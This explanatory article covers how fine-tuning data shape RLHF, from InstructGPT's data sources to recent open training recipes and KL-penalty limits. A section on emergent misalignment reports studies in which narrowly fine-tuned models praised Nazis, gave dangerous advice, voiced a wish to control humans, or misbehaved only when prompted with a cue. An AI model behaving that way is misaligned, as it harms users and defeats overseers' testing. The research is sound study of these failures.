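# How supervised fine-tuning data shape RLHF: expert demonstrations, user logs, quality and quantity

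## The stages of RLHF and who supplies the data for each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where people can tell a good answer from a bad one but cannot write down a rule for doing so. Before applying it, developers usually train the model to imitate a set of example answers, and these examples determine where reinforcement learning starts. The examples come from paid annotators and experts, other models, or the logs of an earlier system and its users.

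The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives as the method's main early reference a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had people compare clips of an agent playing Atari games and trained the agent on the comparisons. Researchers began applying the method to text in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3, and its three-step training process became standard. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the process in enough detail to show who supplied the data for each step.

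### From text predictor to RLHF model

RLHF starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a huge quantity of web text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Such a model continues the text it is given, so it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and then Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this. The training data are demonstrations: prompts, each paired with an answer that the model is to imitate, whoever or whatever wrote that answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to make

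$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

small on average, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after reading $x$. Pretraining minimises the same kind of quantity. The main difference is in the data, along with the fact that developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here an action is a whole answer. The policy that SFT produces is usually the initial policy, the one with which the reinforcement stage begins.

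Next comes the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a language model that had already been through fine-tuning, replaced its last layer and trained it on comparisons. A hired labeller saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them, so that nine answers yielded 36 pairs from a single sitting. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, training minimises

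$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer. Only gaps count, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it by shifting all scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, which means that a positive reward marked an answer that the reward model scored above the average demonstration.

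In the last stage, the policy receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score for it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, keeps it from drifting too far. No human writes answers in this stage, but the demonstrations still influence the model because the fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference, and because fine-tuned models also wrote most of the answers that labellers ranked for the reward model.

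OpenAI ran this stage with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of answers that do better than a separately trained value network predicted and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that recent work favours methods without a value network. Direct preference optimization (DPO) differs more from PPO, since it needs no reward model and samples no new answers during training. It uses existing pairs of answers and adjusts the policy directly to favour the preferred answer in each pair.

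Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can use the same algorithms as RLHF, but its reward comes from a program that checks the answer rather than from human opinion. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. This works for mathematics and programming. RLHF is still used for tasks that a program can't check this way, such as writing a letter of condolence.

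### What users and labellers each supplied to InstructGPT

OpenAI could not at first take all its prompts from real users, because people who used GPT-3 through its programming interface (API) seldom typed plain instructions. They had learned to write prompts that a text predictor would continue in a useful way. So the company asked its labellers to write the first prompts themselves. The labellers wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on use cases that people had described when they applied for API access. OpenAI released a first model trained on this material to customers in early 2021 and collected the instructions they gave it.

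The sizes of the three training sets, counted in prompts, show the trace of this history.

| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | Labellers | No separate judge |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Models, mostly straight after SFT | Labellers, by ranking |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The policy in training | The reward model |

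Labellers wrote 89 per cent of the SFT prompts and all of the answers, although Ouyang and colleagues describe their prompts as coming primarily from the API, which is true of the project as a whole. The 11,295 labeller prompts are also less varied than that number suggests, because OpenAI built several training items from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. Demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, even though the customers' prompts were much shorter. A model trained only on the labellers' prompts would have had few examples of the longer, open-ended writing that customers mostly wanted.

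The "customers" were people who tried the models in the Playground, OpenAI's test page, where a notice told them that the company might train on their prompts. OpenAI did not use prompts from products that customers had built on the API. It used at most about 200 prompts per user and removed personal details from the training data. For most of the project, users came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so their prompts were real but hardly representative of the public's.

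The labellers were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI screened candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft threshold of 75 per cent. It also graded the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts, looking for a score of about 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. None of this tested knowledge of a subject such as law or medicine, so the labellers were experts only in a loose sense.

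The labellers also had to infer what a customer wanted from the text of the prompt alone, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences could be wrong. Labellers agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. Their instructions were to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

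In the SFT stage, OpenAI trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after the first epoch and then rose, which is a sign of overfitting and usually a reason to stop. Yet further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. A plausible explanation is that the loss measures how much probability the model gives to a particular labeller's exact words, so a model that becomes too sure of one phrasing can have a high loss and still write answers that people like. OpenAI therefore chose its SFT model by reward-model score rather than loss. Because the ratings were of the SFT model itself, they don't show whether the extra epochs made it a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

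Reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning alone. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73 per cent of the time.

### Prompt, answer and judgement

The InstructGPT table has separate columns for three roles, and much confusion about training data comes from treating them as one. "User data" may mean that users wrote the questions, that a model learned to copy the replies users received, or that users' reactions determined which replies were good. These are different kinds of training data, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. "Expert data" is ambiguous in the same way, since an expert can write a problem, solve it, or grade someone else's solution.

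Training data differ in who wrote the prompt, who wrote the answer, and who judged the answer. The most important combinations are listed below. A "logged" prompt or answer comes from the record of a deployed model's use.

| Combination | Prompt | Answer | Judgement | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answer to an expert prompt | Paid annotator or expert | Paid annotator or expert | The writer's own standard, sometimes a reviewer's | Demonstration |
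| Expert answer to a logged prompt | User | Paid annotator or expert | As above | Demonstration |
| Model answer to a logged prompt | User | A model, at some later time | Annotator, reward model or program | Comparison, reinforcement learning, or demonstration after selection |
| Logged answer copied as it stands | User | The model deployed at the time | Nobody | Demonstration |
| User reaction used as a judgement | User | The model deployed at the time | The same user | Preference label or reward |

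InstructGPT used the sources in the first three rows. OpenAI took only the prompts from its logs. Copying logged answers is the cheapest way to get demonstrations, but unless somebody sorts the good answers from the bad, it teaches the new model to behave like the old one, including its faults. In the last row, the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer. That person knows what the prompt was meant to get, which a hired labeller doesn't, but may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

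### The pipeline in 2025 and 2026

Current practice keeps the three steps but adds others, and models now write much of the training data. Lambert traces this change through a few openly documented recipes. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by models such as GPT-4o, then about a million preference pairs, and then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

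DeepSeek trained R1, a 2025 reasoning model, by alternating SFT with reinforcement learning. The company first used reinforcement learning to train a preliminary model, R1-Zero, and heavily filtered its output to obtain more than 100,000 worked solutions. It fine-tuned its base model on these and then ran RLVR on a large scale. Next, it sampled answers from the resulting model and kept those that passed selection to assemble about 800,000 new demonstrations, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. After a second round of SFT, it ran a final round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards with reward models of human preference. When training alternates in this way, the stages are less distinct, because answers that a policy finds through reinforcement learning become demonstrations for the next round of SFT.

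Developers can fine-tune a model without commissioning any new human writing, as Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did at Amazon in *Rufus-Air*. They started from a public base model and used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, about 700 times as many examples as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Several of the datasets contain answers by other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Seven reinforcement stages followed: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. The stages are ordered roughly from rewards that are harder to exploit to those that are easier, where exploiting a reward means finding answers that score well without being good. Checks by program come early, and the learned reward model comes last so that the policy spends less time training against it. The team acknowledges that some of its conclusions rest on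 experience rather than full controlled comparisons.

In the instruction-following stage, models often wrote the user's side of the conversation as well. A large model wrote sets of constraints ("exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words") and the programs to check them. In a second dataset, a model played a user who kept revising the request to trip the assistant up. For RLHF, Chang and colleagues used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference data, but did not train on its answers or labels. Instead, the policy wrote new answers and an existing open reward model scored them. The source and quality of the prompts still mattered. Training on the same set without first filtering out defective records made coding and instruction following noticeably worse, and prompts from another public set were too complex for the reward model to score reliably.

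The balance of effort has also shifted toward SFT. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the reinforcement stage. For Rufus-Air, SFT was the largest expense among the stages the team could account for, and the team treats it as the stage that builds broad ability, which reinforcement then refines. Repeating the data helped less at this scale. The model's scores on held-out benchmarks levelled out within the first epoch, although the training loss kept falling through the second and third. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that performance peaked after about one and a half epochs. OpenAI's sixteen passes over some 13,000 demonstrations therefore look like a poor guide to training on millions.

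NVIDIA's recipe relies on models for demonstrations too. Versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote the answers in its competition mathematics set, about 4.4 million in all. Reinforcement learning then proceeds largely domain by domain, and one of the stages is RLHF. Because later stages can undo earlier gains, Yang and colleagues add on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and the best intermediate model in each domain supplies the training signal on them. According to Lambert, several large open models of 2026, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, merge nine or more such specialists in this way. The makers of the most capable closed models have not published their full recipes, so the public does not know how much human writing still goes into their demonstrations.

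## What a model learns by imitating demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answers more probable. Nothing in its objective depends on whether those answers are correct or whether anyone would like them. Averaged over a set $D$ of demonstrations and written out token by token, the loss from the previous section is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

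where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The inner sum is the log-probability of the whole answer. On prompts like those in $D$, the loss rewards copying. On other prompts the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises, and there researchers have had some surprises.

### Copying a mixture of demonstrators

Suppose that many people answer the same type of prompt, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of them who give the answer $y$. The average loss on that prompt is then

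$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers. It measures how much the answers vary, and training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrators' distribution and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators did. If a careful group wrote some of the answers and a careless group wrote the rest, the best-fitting model blends the two groups' answers in the same proportions.

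If 70 per cent of the demonstrations for a type of prompt are right and the other 30 per cent share one error, a model fitted to them will make that error in about three samples out of ten. If the model gives the right answer with probability $q$, its loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would have a higher loss, 0.93, because it would assign only 5 per cent of its probability to an answer that makes up 30 per cent of the data.

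A developer might not notice the error under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, because the error never appears as long as the right answer is more probable. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy with some randomness, so the error appears there at its full rate. Greedy decoding can also make the error more frequent. If people write the right answer in seven ways, each with a different opening and a 10 per cent share, and the error always has the same wording, the error's opening is the most probable at 30 per cent, and greedy decoding produces it every time.

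The 30 per cent is an average over all prompts of that type. If careless answers tend to follow badly spelled questions, or to start in a recognisable way, the model can learn these patterns, and its error rate will then be higher in some contexts and lower in others.

### The case of the Reddit summaries

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI ran a study with demonstrations of plainly mixed quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts and the short summaries that users had added to their own posts. From about 3 million posts, the team kept 123,169, choosing forums that a general reader could follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. It then trained GPT-3-style models in the three steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. Reddit users had written both the prompts and the answers, and hired labellers judged the summaries.

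Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. The Reddit users' own summaries got the top mark 23 per cent of the time, and summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model after SFT got it 20 per cent of the time. These figures are close, as we would expect from the argument above if the model had learned to write like its demonstrators. After RLHF, summaries from a model of the same size got the top mark 45 per cent of the time.

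In direct comparisons with summaries written by users, labellers preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61 per cent of the time and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43 per cent of the time. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the preference gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the users' about 65 per cent of the time.

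Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether an SFT model's log-probability could measure summary quality. Given two summaries from RLHF models, labellers preferred the one with the higher log-probability no more than half the time. The reward model's scores matched their choice 62 per cent of the time. The team used greedy decoding in its final evaluations because it worked better than random sampling, so the SFT scores were, if anything, too high.

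The study shows that RLHF can produce a model that writes better summaries than the mediocre demonstrations it imitated, but not how much of that gain good demonstrations would have achieved on their own. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and OpenAI did not put the same effort into writing better summaries to imitate.

### Errors that build up over a long answer

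Another weakness of imitation is that mistakes can compound over a long response. In training, the model learns to continue text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues its own. Once it writes something no demonstrator would have written, it has no examples of how to continue, so another mistake becomes more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for behaviour cloning, which is imitation by ordinary supervised learning. Suppose a task takes $H$ steps and the learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured in situations the expert would reach. A departure at step $t$ may spoil all $H - t$ remaining steps. The expected damage over the whole task can therefore reach about $\varepsilon H^2/2$, which quadruples when the task doubles in length. Ross and Bagnell showed that this quadratic growth does occur in a toy problem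 with three states.

For a language model, each token is a step. If the model departs from the demonstrators at one token in a thousand, about 39 per cent of 500-token answers will contain a departure, as will more than 99 per cent of 5,000-token answers. Many departures, such as a synonym, are harmless, but a wrong line in a long calculation usually isn't.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the quadratic growth comes from the older analysis, which counted mistakes step by step, and that imitation with the log loss can avoid it. The log loss is the one that SFT uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved a bound of the form

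$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The left side is the expected reward of the expert $\pi^\star$ minus that of the imitator $\hat\pi$. On the right, $R$ is the largest total reward for one attempt, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length $H$ does not appear. Intuitively, this is because the log loss is summed over each answer, so it measures how close the imitator is to the expert on whole answers. If the two write nearly the same answers with nearly the same frequency, their rewards can't differ much, however long the answers are.

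The bound depends on conditions that language models do not always meet. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, which a language model does. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range as answers get longer, which is true when a reward model gives one score to a whole answer. If reward accumulates step by step, the gap grows in proportion to length. When experts vary in what they do, as human writers do, the gap can still grow quadratically with length unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense.

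The most doubtful condition is that the learner's set of policies must contain the expert's policy. A doctor who answers from years of practice, or after looking something up, may follow a policy that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces. Foster and colleagues extend their analysis to this case but do not study it in depth.

The researchers trained experts by reinforcement learning to walk in a simulator and to play an Atari game, then trained models to imitate them on tasks of different lengths. The performance gap between imitator and expert did not grow with task length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Simplified text-generation tests gave mostly similar results, though the researchers call those results more nuanced.

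An older remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it actually reaches. On-policy distillation, which NVIDIA used in its recipe, is similar but replaces the expert with a stronger model. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, such interactive methods cannot beat log-loss imitation, although they expect them to help in practice for reasons that current theory does not capture. The bound compares the imitator only with the expert, so a model that perfectly imitates careless writers over 5,000 tokens satisfies it.

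### Style and knowledge

Some features of a demonstration are much easier to copy than others. In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations users posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal or better.

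On benchmarks, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models at general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13 per cent of the time and the imitation model 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 per cent for the base model to 98 per cent for the imitation model. The team concluded that crowd workers without special knowledge were mistaking confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

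The team also tried a narrower dataset of 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31 on this benchmark.

| Base model | No imitation | Trained on broad conversations | Trained on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

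Six thousand question-and-answer pairs can hardly have contained most of the facts in the test. They more likely taught the model to state briefly what it already knew. This agrees with the view of Gudibande and colleagues that a modest amount of fine-tuning extracts knowledge from pretraining and adds little. Format probably also explains part of the drop in the middle column, since the team points to a tension between conversational training data and benchmarks that expect short answers.

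These results come from weak base models and datasets that are small by present standards. The team said that broadly matching ChatGPT by imitation would take an enormous and far more diverse collection of answers. Amazon and NVIDIA have since built collections of that kind, and Amazon's team credits SFT with building broad ability. Neither company tried to repeat the 2023 experiment, but their recipes make it hard to argue that imitation teaches only style, regardless of scale.

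Gudibande and colleagues repeated an earlier argument by others that training a model on demonstrations containing facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. The person who wrote the demonstration knows these facts, but the model has no basis for stating them.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They first measured what the base model knew by asking it factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. For each question they used ten different prompts with worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which happened for 36 per cent of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts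 and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. By 50 epochs it had learned them all, and accuracy on other questions had fallen in proportion. When the model was trained on unknown facts alone, accuracy on even the best-known questions fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent at the end. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, which suggests that the model had learned more generally to answer without grounds.

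The best training set consisted of facts that the model got right on some prompts and wrong on others. Training on these gave 43.6 per cent accuracy on the full test, against 40.5 per cent for training only on the facts the model knew best. The choice of examples therefore affected more than style, and Gekhman and colleagues contrast this with the hypothesis, discussed in a later section, that fine-tuning mainly teaches a format. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also worked. The model then answered a little over half of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, even after long training.

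The experiment used one model and short factual answers, and some of its runs were far longer than today's SFT. Later work has refined the account without overturning it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates types of knowledge and tasks that earlier experiments had mixed together. It cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant. This complicates commissioning answers from experts, because the more an answer goes beyond what the model knows, the more the model may learn from its confident tone and the less from its content.

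### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

The habit of guessing spread from one kind of question to another. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more startling case, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to control humans.

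How often it did so depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting results. The rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that helped narrow down the cause. In the first, a model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so coding data as such was not the cause. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the prompts so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Broad misalignment did not appear here either, so the effect of identical answers depended on the prompts they were paired with. The original team's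 explanation was that a user's request for insecure code can account for the answer without any malice in the assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which is a problem because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. When the team mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers, or 75 per cent of the code answers, were bad.

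The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. When the SFT data contain bad code or bad advice, making a malicious or sarcastic character more active lowers the loss, because it makes those responses more probable. But such characters also behave badly in other ways. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues decomposed the model's internal activity into separate features and found one that was active mostly on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

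In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Such training may instead damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations.

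Emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more models showed it in one of two training runs. It usually appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of that skill. They conclude that it is an avoidable product of overtraining. But in their second experiment, training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and the misalignment appeared so early that no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90 per cent of the task performance. Since several of their test questions concern safety and harm, the models may have learned some of this misalignment directly from the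 medical advice, rather than generalising from it to unrelated topics.

A few good examples can undo most of the damage. When Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned model further on secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent within 35 small training steps. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code.

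These rates come from ordinary test questions, which Dubiński and colleagues showed can miss a lot. They repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
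| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| Good chat answers with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Good chat answers with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The mixture argument helps explain this. If a model can tell from the prompt which kind of demonstration it is dealing with, it can fit both kinds without blending them, and behave well or badly according to context. GPT-4.1 models trained on the harmless version of the coding data also gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question came with a similar educational framing, though GPT-4o models hardly ever did. Order seems to matter as well, since good examples removed far more of the hidden behaviour when they came after the bad ones than when the two were mixed.

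The mixed case is closest to ordinary practice, where there are a few bad demonstrations among many good ones. But these experiments mostly used deliberately bad answers written by a model. With natural human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The same team also produced emergent misalignment without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Unlike under SFT, the starting model made a difference. Versions of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. The team suggests this is because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so its initial behaviour has more influence on what it learns.

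## How the initial policy limits what reinforcement learning can reach

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it can rarely reward a good answer that the initial policy almost never produces. The KL penalty and, in RLHF, the reward model add further limits that also depend on the SFT model.

### What the KL penalty allows

For a single prompt $x$, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

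$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its price. To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

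where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this expression for the reward back into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

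Suppose there are only two answers, the better one scores 1 more than the other, and $\beta=0.2$. At the optimum, the odds of the better answer are $e^{5}$, or about 148, times what they were under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the better answer 1 per cent of the time, its probability ends near 60 per cent. If its probability starts at 0.01 per cent, it ends near 1.5 per cent. The reward and the penalty are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting probability. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

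Answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the SFT model. If the reward model scores lists and paragraphs alike, and the SFT model writes lists four times as often, the optimal policy also writes lists four times as often. Habits learned from the demonstrations can therefore survive reinforcement learning wherever the reward does not depend on them. This assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one, so the results of real training can differ.

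Developers can loosen the restraint without removing it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which scores on a programming benchmark suddenly dropped, or gains levelled off while the KL divergence jumped. The team then refreshed the reference policy and the optimiser's internal state. In the two-answer example, moving the reference to the first optimum would let the rarer answer's odds grow 148-fold again, raising its probability from 1.5 per cent to about 69 per cent. Two full rounds at $\beta=0.2$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta=0.1$.

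### How sampling limits training

Many recent reasoning runs use a very small KL penalty or none. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, removed the penalty from their main comparison of algorithms to avoid constraining learning, as two earlier projects, DAPO and Oat-Zero, had done. They separately tried a coefficient of 0.001, which is still tiny when rewards are 0 and 1. Taken literally, the formula would then let the odds grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$, so the penalty would hardly stop even very rare answers from becoming common.

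The initial policy still matters, because training can reward only the answers it samples. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a prompt succeeds, and let the algorithm sample $K$ attempts, called rollouts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each rollout independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 16 rollouts succeeds is about 56 per cent when $p$ is 5 per cent, but only 1.6 per cent when $p$ is 0.1 per cent.

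GRPO learns nothing about the task from a group in which every rollout fails. It gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it changes the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. If all 16 rewards are 0, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the reward produces no gradient. The same happens when all 16 succeed. With a single success, the successful rollout has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure one of about −0.26, so one lucky answer can change the policy a good deal. PPO can still learn something from a group of failures, since its value network may have predicted a higher reward. But making wrong answers less likely does not show the model which answer is right.

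The table compares the two limits for a prompt with one right and one wrong type of answer. The second column uses the penalty and reward gap from the earlier example, and the other two columns leave out the penalty.

| Starting probability of success | Probability at the KL optimum | Chance of any success in 16 rollouts | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 56% | 20 |
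| 1% | 60% | 15% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.16% | 10,000 |

These figures treat each prompt in isolation. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TailSFT* that in a real run, learning on easier prompts may raise the success rate on harder ones. A prompt that starts out of reach may therefore come within reach later.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied theoretically how the base model affects the amount of training needed. They analysed a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of reward queries needed for training grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with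 the answer's length.

The same analysis shows that a process reward, which checks the answer after every token, can avoid the need for exponentially many attempts. With ten possible tokens at each of 20 positions, a random guess at the whole answer has a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of being right, whereas finding the answer one token at a time takes at most 200 checks. Practical process rewards usually grade whole steps of reasoning and are sometimes wrong, so the actual reduction will be smaller.

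### Coverage and pass@K

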